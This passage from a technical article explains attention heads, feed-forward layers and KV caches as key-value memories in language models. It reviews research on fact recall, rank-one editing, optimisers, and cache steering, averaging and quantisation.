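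This bears on the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Kadem and Zheng also review a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith, who found only a weak correlation between a token's attention weight and its importance as measured by gradients. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that critics and defenders were using different standards. An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, and only an intervention can test faithfulness. The sink is a simple example of a plausible explanation that is not faithful. The weight of 0.8 in the table accurately describes one step of the computation but is a poor guide to the result.

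### One head with several memories

A single head can act as several memories with different kinds of address, although it is often treated as one. The Claude 3.5 Haiku head that links newlines, the pieces of long words and the digits of years is an example. Researchers first knew it as a line-width head, which helps the model track line length. Luger and colleagues found the other two functions only when they looked at a broad sample of text.

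The algebra allows this because the QK and OV circuits can each be a sum of parts:

$$W_Q^\top W_K = M_{\text{line}} + M_{\text{word}} + M_{\text{year}}, \qquad W_O W_V = N_{\text{line}} + N_{\text{word}} + N_{\text{year}}.$$

If each part responds to different directions in the residual stream, a newline activates only the first part of each sum, and the head behaves like three separate memories. The functions still share one softmax, so the head can put its full attention weight on only one source for any query.

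The head's outputs form separate clusters, as its queries and keys do, so later layers can identify which function the head has just performed. A single neuron always writes along the same direction, so other neurons must resolve the ambiguity. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can combine unrelated functions without this problem because its output has higher rank.

The researchers found the clusters with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which vectors vary most. These directions may not affect the attention score, and the researchers treat the method as a source of hypotheses. They have not run a stronger test, which would split the head into three heads and check that the three together reproduce the original. Even for a single function, explaining individual examples may not reveal the whole rule, as the unexpected cutoff at 1986 showed.

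Luger and colleagues suspect that the reverse also happens, with one memory spread over several heads, but they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

These findings barely weaken the causal claim, because in each function the head still uses keys to select and values to deliver. But they do undermine claims about what "the keys of this head" encode that are based on a single task. Such a claim may be right for multiple-choice questions or line breaks but wrong for most of the text on which the head is active.

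### When other heads take over

A whole model can often still retrieve a piece of information after the key that serves as its address is removed, because a later head can compensate. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the score for "Sally", and a later head adds nothing while the early one works but 1.5 when it stops. Removing the key that the early head uses then lowers the score by only 0.5. An experimenter who measured only the total score would greatly underestimate the key's importance.

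This can happen because the later head computes its query from a residual stream that includes the early head's output. If the early head has already supplied "Sally", the stream at the reading position no longer resembles one that is missing a name. This compensation differs from plain redundancy, in which both heads always contribute.

The Aunt Sally experiment of Kamath and colleagues gives some evidence that other heads compensate for an intervention by changing where they read. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. The two conditions differed only in whether the other heads could change where they read, so these changes must, on balance, have worked against the intervention. The researchers call this the "hydra head" effect and leave a closer study for later. They have not shown which heads compensate,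 or whether those heads find "Sally" by the same address.

Older results are consistent with this. Kadem and Zheng describe studies from 2019 in which researchers could remove most of a model's heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. In one, Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that most made little difference on their own. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important. The image-reading model described earlier also usually answered correctly when its main letter-reading heads could no longer attend to the image.

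When an address is removed, other heads can compensate, which weakens many tests of the causal claim more than it weakens the claim itself. Removing the address has a stronger effect when the other attention patterns are frozen, as expected if keys determine where heads read. In ordinary use those patterns are not frozen, so making a model ignore a piece of information requires blocking every route by which later heads could still find it.

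### Whether anything is stored

A more radical objection is that attention cannot be a memory because keys and values contain nothing new. The text and the weights fully determine them. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument and calls the KV cache "entirely redundant". A token's residual stream vector, its position and the weights are enough to compute both its key and its value. The researchers removed the cache from six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything at each step. The models, always choosing the most probable token, produced exactly the same 30 tokens as before. In Gemma 3 4B, a residual stream vector takes 5 KB per token, compared with 136 KB for the keys and values of all layers.

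This saving requires extra computation, because the key in layer 20 is a projection of that layer's residual stream, which depends on what earlier heads read from other tokens. A single vector saved from an early layer is enough only if the model also has the other tokens' vectors from that layer and reruns the layers in between. Qasim and colleagues also found a small asymmetry between keys and values. In layers that read only a window of recent text, they could recompute values exactly from the residual stream alone, but recomputing keys also required the token's position in the window.

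Their result is correct, and the architecture more or less guarantees it. But it concerns where the cache's contents come from, whereas the memory description concerns how the model uses them. A book's index is also redundant, since it could be compiled again from the text, but readers still use it to find pages. While a model is generating text, its heads read the cached keys and values and have no other access to earlier tokens. If an experimenter replaces the cached values with those from another prompt, the answer often matches the replacement values and contradicts the text, so the causal claim still holds.

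The location claim, already weak for lasting knowledge, does not hold. A cache saves the results of a computation, and a model that loses it can rebuild it from the text, though this takes time. A learned store, such as the weights, holds what training has put there, and rereading the prompt cannot restore it.

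## What the weights store: value-output matrices and feed-forward layers

Researchers use "key-value memory" for both the pairs that attention computes anew for each text and the associations that training stores in the weights. The weights hold lasting knowledge, such as the fact that jam contains fruit.

### Feed-forward layers as fixed memories

A feed-forward layer multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ by a first matrix, applies a simple function $f$ to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If $k_i$ is row $i$ of the first matrix and $v_i$ is column $i$ of the second, the output is

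$$\text{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i.$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) points out that this closely resembles the attention formula. The vector $x$ acts as the query, and each row of the first matrix is a key whose value is the corresponding column of the second. The main difference is the lack of a softmax, so the pairs don't compete for weight. The layer can return many values at full strength or none at all, and it doesn't need anything like an attention sink.

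"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines a 16-layer language model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each feed-forward layer. The researchers sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to meaning, such as a passage being about television shows.

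Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the model's output embeddings, which produces a ranking of possible next words. They then checked whether the top-ranked word was the one that followed the passage that most activated the corresponding key. The two words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. Some key-value pairs in the upper layers therefore link a pattern to its likely continuation, but the great majority showed no such link in this test.

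A prediction also rarely comes from a single pair. A typical passage activated 10% to 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word matched none of the individual pairs' top words.

Many newer models add a gate, which makes the coefficient of $v_i$ a product of two terms, $(g_i \cdot x)\, f(k_i \cdot x)$. Each value then has two keys. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, tested whether the individual pairs are still interpretable in recent models. It compared them with the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers. The results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B include a baseline with random weights:

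| Measure | Feed-forward pairs | Sparse autoencoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a written description predicts when a feature is active | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Accuracy of probes that use a few features | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Splitting of one concept over several features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Separation of properties that tend to occur together | 0.041 | 0.170 | 0.004 |

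The pairs score nearly as well as the autoencoder on the first two measures, but random weights score only slightly worse. These scores are therefore better evidence that the two methods are similar than that either finds what the model has learned. The autoencoder does clearly better on the last measure, although the researchers found that measure unstable.

One of the researchers also rated 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from, and saw a clear pattern in 14 of the feed-forward pairs and 15 of the autoencoder features. The earlier study found a pattern for every key. Its looser criteria probably explain part of the gap, because the students could name several patterns per key and each had to occur in only three of the 25 passages.

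The same study confirms that the layer's output is a sum of many contributions. The ten most active key-value pairs alone reproduced only 16% of the output's variance in Gemma 2 2B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. Although a feed-forward layer has the form of a key-value memory, examining one pair at a time therefore misses most of its output.

### Induction as a set of learned associations

Attention's own matrices can also store associations. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat each weight matrix as a sum of outer products, like the simplest memory described earlier, except that training writes the pairs instead of the text. Suppose a matrix $W$ receives the embedding $e_z$ of a token $z$ and has to predict the next token, where $u_k$ is the output embedding of token $k$. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes $W$ by

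$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_{z,k} p(z)\,\big[\,p(k \mid z) - \hat{p}(k \mid z)\,\big]\; u_k e_z^\top,$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ the model's prediction. Training strengthens the link from $z$ to $k$ when the model underestimates $k$, and weakens it when the model overestimates $k$. The factor $p(z)$ makes links from common tokens grow faster.

Bietti and colleagues used this to study how induction develops. They generated sequences of characters with the statistics of Shakespeare's plays, but in each sequence certain trigger characters were always followed by a particular character, chosen anew for that sequence. A two-layer transformer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, compared with about 55% for one layer. In a simplified version with random, fixed embeddings, three matrices are enough to solve the task:

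| Matrix | Pairs it stores |
|---|---|
| QK circuit, first layer | Each position with the position before it |
| QK circuit, second layer | Each token with the copy of that token written by the first layer |
| Output matrix, second layer | The value of each token with the same token as a prediction |

For example, the second QK circuit is

$$W_{QK}^{(2)} = \sum_k e_k \big(W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} e_k\big)^\top.$$

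None of these pairs is specific to a particular text. A model can continue "Anna Oslo … Anna" with "Oslo" even if its weights contain no link between Anna and Oslo. The weights link "Anna" to a copied "Anna", and the value of "Oslo" to the prediction "Oslo". The cache temporarily holds the pairing of the two names, and the model needs the learned links to use it.

Training the QK circuits achieved nothing until the output matrix had learned its pairs. The output matrix can learn first because the correct character is always somewhere in the text, even when attention is spread evenly over it. Once the output matrix works, attending to the right place improves the prediction, which gives the QK circuits a training signal. Bietti and colleagues also found that the model learned the general statistics of character pairs, which the feed-forward layer can store, faster than it learned induction.

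### A value matrix that recalls instead of copying

An induction head returns a token from the text, but recalling a fact often requires a token that the text doesn't contain. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies how attention could supply it. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the wording of a prompt can easily change a language model's correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-2 and Gemma 2B put the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but answered "Chicago" if the prompt first stated that the tower is not in Chicago. Words merely related to a wrong answer could also make the model prefer it, so copying alone doesn't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that words in the prompt act as clues for an associative memory, regardless of what the sentence means.

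They built an artificial task to examine this. Each token corresponds to a string of zeros and ones, which stand for hidden concepts, and the prompt mixes tokens similar to the answer with random ones. If the answer is 101, the prompt might contain 001, 111 and 100, which each differ from it in one digit. A value matrix could solve this by storing a link from every token to each token that differs from it in one digit. 101 then receives links from all three of these tokens, while 000, 011 and 110 receive links from only two each.

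Attention collects the evidence and gives less weight to noise, and the value matrix then retrieves the answer. Jiang and colleagues proposed a memory of this general kind and found that trained one-layer transformers resembled it. Their model has no feed-forward layer, so the result shows that $W_V$ can hold lasting knowledge. The content a head delivers can therefore come from both the text and the matrix that processes it.

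### How many facts the weights can hold

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many associations such matrices can store. They start with a single $d \times d$ matrix that links each input $x$ to an answer $f(x)$, with random unit vectors $e_x$ for inputs and $u_y$ for answers. The model gives the answer with the highest score:

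$$u_y^\top W e_x = \sum_{x'} (u_y \cdot u_{f(x')})\,(e_{x'} \cdot e_x), \qquad W = \sum_{x'} u_{f(x')}\, e_{x'}^\top.$$

For the right answer, the term with $x' = x$ equals 1. Most other terms are products of two dot products of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each is about $1/d$, and $N$ of them add up to roughly $\sqrt{N}/d$. This noise stays below the signal of 1 until $N$ approaches $d^2$. Nichani and colleagues prove that if every input has a different answer, a matrix can store a number of associations proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

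This is far more than the $d$ pairs that a matrix can return exactly. In the earlier example of 65 pairs in 64 dimensions, where the interference was as large as the value, the noise in the score of a typical answer is only about 0.13. A language model can benefit from this because it only has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, not reproduce a vector exactly.

A feed-forward layer with $m$ pairs can store a number of associations proportional to $md$. In both cases, capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

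The main theorems concern whole facts. There are $S$ subjects, such as countries, and $R$ relations, such as "capital", with at most $D$ possible answers per relation. Each prompt hides one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens. A one-layer transformer with $H$ heads of dimension $d_h$ can answer every question correctly under either of two sets of conditions, again apart from logarithmic factors:

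| Where the facts are stored | Conditions on size |
|---|---|
| Value and output matrices | $H d_h \gtrsim S + R$ and $d \gtrsim \max(R, D)$ |
| Feed-forward layer | $H d_h \gtrsim S + R$ and $md \gtrsim SR$, with $m$ at least the number of facts that share an answer |

If $S \geq R \geq D$, the first set requires a number of attention parameters proportional to $SR$, the number of facts. No method can use far fewer parameters, because each fact requires the model to distinguish up to $D$ answers, which takes three bits when there are eight possible answers.

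The attention-only design stores facts in its value and output matrices, which map "France" to all the answers about France and "capital" to all capitals. Only "Paris" is in both sets, so it gets the highest total score. In the design with a feed-forward layer, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital", and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to "Paris".

When Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers, the number of facts the models could store grew linearly with their size. For a set of 1,024 facts, the models could trade attention parameters for feed-forward parameters and remain almost perfectly accurate, provided they had enough attention parameters to find the subject and relation. Because the facts were random, a real model might do better by exploiting regularities. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist. For a simplified model, Nichani and colleagues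 prove that training passes through a stage in which the model relies on the relation alone, so if asked for the capital of France, it would give the capital of a random country.

### The recall of one fact in a trained model

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 (in a version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The answer, "Apple", is not in the prompt. They identified three steps, which use the two kinds of memory in different ways:

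| Step | What happens | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Early feed-forward layers add facts about the company at "Music" | Learned associations in the feed-forward weights |
| Relation | Attention brings information about ownership to "by" | Cached values at the words after the name |
| Extraction | Later heads read from "Music" and write "Apple" at "by" | The cached value at "Music", sometimes combined with a learned association in the head's OV circuit |

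For the first step, the researchers converted the vector at the last token of the subject's name into a list of its 50 most prominent words. In the later layers, almost half of these words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that token reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

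Blocking the last position's attention to certain words, over several layers at a time, shows when information from those words reaches it. Blocking the words outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the name lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the words outside the name had its largest effect in earlier layers, so the last position receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

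In GPT-2, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than copy the most obvious content. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten words that some head's OV circuit produced from a token of the subject's name. This calculation is approximate because it used the original token embeddings instead of the enriched vectors that heads read, but it suggests that some heads add knowledge from their own weights, as the value matrix did in the artificial task.

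In the third step of the 2023 account, the relation at the last position acts as a query that extracts the right fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Some heads extract facts about the subject whatever the question is, and one still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country. Others respond to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, whatever the subject is. A third group does both, and feed-forward layers also promote answers that fit the relation. The right answer ranks highest because all of these sources promote it.

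This is close to the attention-only design of Nichani and colleagues, in which "Paris" scores highest because it is both a fact about France and a capital. A head can therefore attend to the right token without retrieving the right fact, because selection can happen later, when the heads' outputs are added together.

The first step may differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name with noise, restores one component's original output, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Restoring early feed-forward layers helped most in GPT and Llama models, as expected, but early attention layers mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen.

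In a second test, however, Choe and colleagues kept those attention layers corrupted while restoring the rest, and the Qwen models lost little. They attribute this to the test's failure to suppress attention fully, and a third test, which set the layers' outputs to zero, again favoured attention. Alternatively, the information may have several routes, so restoring attention could be enough to recover a fact even if disabling it does little harm. Either way, a fact's location in GPT-2 is a poor guide to its location in Qwen.

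### Rank-one editing and the problem of location

If a weight matrix stores facts as outer products, it should be possible to change a fact by adding one more. This is the idea behind ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a linear memory. Let $k_*$ be the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of the subject's name, and let $v_*$ be an output that would make the model give the new answer. The edit is

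$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*},$$

where $C$ describes how such input vectors vary across ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Without $C$, this is the delta rule from the earlier discussion of interference. Including $C$ directs the change away from the directions that other subjects use most, which limits the damage to other facts. The word "key" has shifted again here, because $k_*$ contains the coefficients of all the layer's pairs, whereas in the 2020 account each row of the first matrix was a key.

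ROME worked well when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested it on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Their main score measures how much an edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise. The score averaged 99% for edits to layer 6, the usual choice, and over 96% for every other layer they tested except the last.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to help choose which layers to edit, assuming that an edit works best where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption fact by fact. In layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13, and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

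Almost all edits outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But edits succeeded even in layers where tracing found little trace of the fact, and this is a problem for the assumption. Such edits can work because all layers add to the same residual stream, where a strong new association from one layer can outweigh an old one from another. Hase and colleagues also designed a task that closely matched tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite a corrupted subject. Tracing predicted success on this task to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

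Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a more general conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at a given location in a model, and in their example, edits at random locations could change the behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. A successful rank-one edit therefore shows that a matrix can store a new association, but not that it stored the old one.

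### Evidence from optimisers

Research on training methods offers a different kind of evidence, because it doesn't depend on tracing individual facts. Muon is an optimiser that often trains language models faster than Adam, the usual choice. It takes the gradient of a weight matrix, averaged over recent steps, and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1:

$$G = \sum_r \sigma_r\, a_r b_r^\top \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_r a_r b_r^\top.$$

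In an outer-product memory, common facts have larger gradients than rare ones because each fact's gradient is scaled by $p(z)$. If the facts use perpendicular directions, their frequencies appear in the gradient's singular values, and Muon learns them at about the same rate. Matrices that store many facts of unequal frequency should therefore benefit most from Muon.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, tested which matrices do. They trained language models with 160 million parameters, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. The table gives the prediction loss after 10,000 steps:

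| Matrices trained with Muon | Ordinary feed-forward layers | Gated feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All of these | 3.565 | 3.513 |

Using Muon for the value, output and feed-forward matrices achieved about 95% of the full improvement. Using it only for the query and key matrices achieved about 9%, although they have as many parameters as the value and output matrices. In a second experiment, models learned biographical facts about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon and Adam did equally well on people who appeared often, but Muon did much better on those who appeared rarely. Again, most of this advantage came from the value, output and feed-forward matrices.

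Wang and colleagues conclude that these matrices are the model's associative memories and that the query and key matrices are not. Their results fit the first claim well, though a faster optimiser is only indirect evidence of what a matrix contains. The second claim conflicts with the work of Bietti and colleagues, in which the query-key circuits also learn sums of outer products. Both could be right if query and key matrices mostly store general matching rules, such as linking each token to its copy, while rare facts are concentrated in the other matrices. The experiments did not test this explanation.

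Studies from 2026 extend the theory, but they assume that a weight matrix is an associative memory instead of testing it. In simulations, *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) found that Muon's advantage over gradient descent was largest early in training. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, both eventually reached a capacity proportional to $d^2$, the same scaling Nichani and colleagues derived. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proves that Muon's error also falls faster than gradient descent's as training is scaled up.

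Kim, Ozkara and Park (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs*, study a memory in which the answers' vectors are much larger in some coordinates than in others, as the internal vectors of trained transformers tend to be. They prove that, for a certain range of sizes, the memory retrieves almost nothing after one step of Muon, but retrieves almost perfectly if the rows of the gradient are rescaled first. A related optimiser that also rescales across layers needed on average 9.6% fewer tokens than Muon to reach the same loss in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The memory model thus helped motivate a better training method, but the token savings were measured on whole models, so they don't show which matrices act as memories.

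## What editing, compressing and training the cache shows

Anyone who runs a model can edit its cache without changing its weights. Engineers do this to save memory, avoid processing the same text twice, or steer what the model writes. Their methods often change only the keys or only the values, so the results are evidence about what each does.

### Steering through cached values

Because of the causal mask, a model can load a stored cache in place of the text that produced it. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) tested this with 700 questions about short passages. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each gave identical answers whether they received the passages as text or as a cache.

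Pustovit then edited the cache. The edit came from 30 pairs of code examples, in which one version checked its inputs and handled errors and the other did neither. Pustovit took the difference between the cached values of the two versions and added it to the values of a new prompt, with a strength $\alpha$ and with the keys left alone:

$$v' = v + \alpha\,(v^{\text{good}} - v^{\text{bad}}).$$

The models wrote code for 15 tasks, and a score from 0 to 9 counted defensive patterns such as error handling. The table gives the scores at each model's best strength, for edits to different layers:

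| Layers edited | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| First third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |

When Pustovit edited every layer, all the code was still syntactically valid. The middle third of the layers produced the whole gain in Qwen and 80% of it in Llama. Putting the contrast into the prompt as text worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80. The scores are also noisy, because they come from fifteen tasks. In a separate experiment with the same kind of contrast and the same strength, Qwen reached only 1.27.

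Strong edits to the cached values can make a model less accurate. Qwen answered 72.5% of 200 questions correctly with the relevant passages in its cache. Editing the values with a contrast for formal writing barely changed this figure at strengths up to 0.7, but reduced it to 40.5% at a strength of 2.

Keys tolerated editing much less than values did. When Pustovit first applied the arithmetic to both keys and values, only 27% of the outputs were valid at a strength of 1. Changing only the values at that strength gave 100% valid outputs in both models.

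Pustovit's explanation is rotary encoding. The cache stores keys after rotation, so adding keys from different positions mixes different rotations. But rotation is linear, so the problem arises only if the positions differ. For three keys at the same position $i$,

$$R_i k + \alpha\,(R_i k^{\text{good}} - R_i k^{\text{bad}}) = R_i\,\big(k + \alpha\,(k^{\text{good}} - k^{\text{bad}})\big),$$

which is a correctly rotated key. Code with error handling is usually longer than code without it, so the tokens of the two versions may well have been out of step. *Doc-to-LoRA* offers some support for blaming rotation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trained a network to write a short cache for a document, and performance started to fall at around 4,000 tokens when the network generated the keys directly. The researchers suspect that it then had to learn to imitate rotary encoding.

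The other explanation is that keys and values have different roles. If keys determine where attention reads, arithmetic on them might fail even with correct rotations. Pustovit's comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because cached keys differ from cached values in both role and rotation. Editing the keys before rotation would be a better test.

### Why errors in keys do more damage

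The two-item memory shows how much the effect of an error can depend on whether a vector serves as a key or a value. A longer query, $(2,6)$, puts 98% of the attention on the item for pie. Let the values be $(1,0)$ for Pete and $(0,1)$ for Ann, so that the keys and values are the same vectors and the same error can be applied to both. Suppose compression turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,\,0.4)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(0,\,0.6)$.

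| Where the error is | Score for jam | Score for pie | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.02 Pete + 0.98 Ann |
| In the keys | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.69 Pete + 0.31 Ann |
| In the values | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.02 Pete + 0.60 Ann |

The error in the keys makes the head attend to the wrong item, and the answer becomes Pete. The same error in the values weakens the signal for Ann, but it remains well ahead of Pete's.

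More generally, an error $\delta_j$ in a key multiplies that item's weight, before normalisation, by $e^{q \cdot \delta_j}$. Errors $\varepsilon_j$ in the values change the output by $\sum_j \alpha_j \varepsilon_j$. This sum is never longer than the largest single error, and it shrinks when a head averages over many tokens with unrelated errors. Key errors can also be harmless if the right item's score is far enough ahead. In the example, the error lowers the score of Ann's item by 4.8 points relative to Pete's. If Ann's item had led by 10 points instead of 4, it would still have received 99% of the attention.

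*VFold* (Verma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made the same change to the keys and to the values of a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. It grouped the layers into adjacent pairs, averaged either the keys or the values of the two layers at each token, and let both layers read the average. With an intact cache, the model solved 80.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a school maths test. Averaging the values reduced this to 79.5%, and averaging the keys reduced it to 2.7%.

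Verma and colleagues point to the softmax as the cause of this gap, because it amplifies changes in keys, while values only enter a weighted sum. Mismatched rotations cannot explain the gap. Both layers rotate a token's key by the same angles, so the average of the two keys is still correctly rotated.

The keys of adjacent layers are almost perpendicular to each other, and so are the values. Averaging two layers' keys or values therefore leaves each layer with half its original vector plus something unrelated. A halved value still points in the right direction, but halving a key also halves its score, which can sharply reduce the item's weight. With 1,000 random competitors in 64 dimensions, the approximation used earlier gives the right item a weight of 0.91 when its score is 10, but only 0.11 when its score is 5.

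The maths test probably understates the harm of averaging values. Verma and colleagues did not average the values of the first four tokens or the latest 128, so a short question was still intact when the model began its answer. Most of the averaged values belonged to the eight worked examples before the question. On RULER, a set of tests with texts of 16,000 tokens, averaging the values lowered the mean score from 92.5 to 79.6. On one RULER task, which asks for the most common words in a list, the score fell from 81.8 to 2.2.

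Verma and colleagues recovered most of this loss with a change of basis. They aligned each layer's values with those of its neighbour before averaging and adjusted the output matrix to compensate. The mean RULER score rose to 91.1 and the score for common words to 75.3. The values of adjacent layers must therefore contain much of the same content in different coordinates. Rotary encoding rules out most changes of basis for keys, so this method can't show how well averaging would preserve aligned keys.

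### Precision and outlier coordinates

A more common way to shrink a cache is to store its numbers less precisely. A simple $b$-bit quantiser spaces $2^b$ levels evenly from the smallest number in a group to the largest, then rounds each number to the nearest level. With two bits, numbers ranging from −1 to 1 get four levels, 0.67 apart. If the group also contains a 10, the levels are 3.67 apart and most of the other numbers round to −1.

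Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *More for Keys, Less for Values*, compared ways of dividing bits between keys and values. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with one worked example in the prompt:

| Model | 2-bit keys, 2-bit values | 2-bit keys, 4-bit values | 4-bit keys, 2-bit values | 4-bit keys, 4-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 54.7% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
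| Phi-4 14B | 75.9% | 78.3% | 91.3% | 92.3% |

Extra bits for the keys recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, while extra bits for the values recovered little. Hariri and colleagues attribute this to the keys' greater length, which makes their rounding errors larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean squared error at two bits was about 6.0 for keys and 0.19 for values on one set of texts. A weakness of this explanation is that the comparison depends on the choice of basis. If a model's keys were ten times as long and its queries a tenth as long, the squared error of the keys would grow a hundredfold, but the attention scores and the model's output would stay the same. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they measure the model's behaviour.

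Those figures depend on how the numbers are rounded. *OScaR* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few coordinates of the keys are far larger than the rest across tokens, whereas the values are more even. Hariri and colleagues rounded token by token, so a few large coordinates could make all the others in a key less precise. KIVI, a 2024 method, avoids this by grouping each coordinate of the keys across many tokens, while still grouping values by token. Su and colleagues added a correction for tokens with unusually short vectors, which in text models are mostly attention sinks. They report almost no loss with two bits for both keys and values. Part of the keys' sensitivity therefore comes from their uneven shape, which a better quantiser can handle, rather than from their role as addresses.

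A key coordinate can be large without being informative. If it has the same value in every key after rotation, it has no effect on attention, like the key bias described earlier.

### How many dimensions keys and values need

Keys tolerate less error than values, but they can be approximated with fewer dimensions. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (Krishnan and Schulz, 2026) compares a matrix of keys with a matrix of values from layer 15 of Mistral-7B, each with one row for each of 1,024 tokens. Approximating the matrices with an error of at most 10% required a rank of 225 for the keys and 576 for the values.

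These figures are for keys before rotary encoding. The encoding rotates the same vector differently at different positions, and in the two models tested it reduced the keys' compressibility by 41% to 64%.

The low rank of keys does not show that they hold only addresses, because 225 dimensions leave ample room for content such as a name. Rank also measures how vectors vary, not how the model uses that variation. *SAKI-RoPE* (2026) makes this point about compressing keys. Strong variation along a direction has no effect on attention scores if queries have no component in that direction, while slight variation can decide the scores if queries have a large component there. An approximation of the keys with a small overall error can therefore still lose information that a head needs to find the right token.

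Studies disagree about whether keys or values should get more dimensions. *PuzzleKV* (2026), which compresses the cache in small pages, scored 79.3 on RULER with rank 14 for keys and rank 12 for values, and 69.8 with the ranks reversed. *Don't be so Stief!* (2026) chose ranks by their effect on each layer's output, and kept a larger share of the dimensions for values than for keys. Both results could be right. Values vary in more directions, so they need more dimensions for the same accuracy, but when dimensions are scarce, attending to the wrong tokens may do more harm than retrieving their values imprecisely.

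### Replacing the prompt while the model writes

VFold and KIVI keep the latest tokens exact, which helps if the model soon relies more on recent tokens than on the prompt. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) examined when a model stops needing the prompt's cache. They let the model read a prompt and generate $W$ tokens as usual, then replaced the prompt's keys and values from layer $L$ onward with those from a donor and let the model continue. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, varying $L$ in steps of three layers and $W$ in steps of five tokens, up to 200 tokens.

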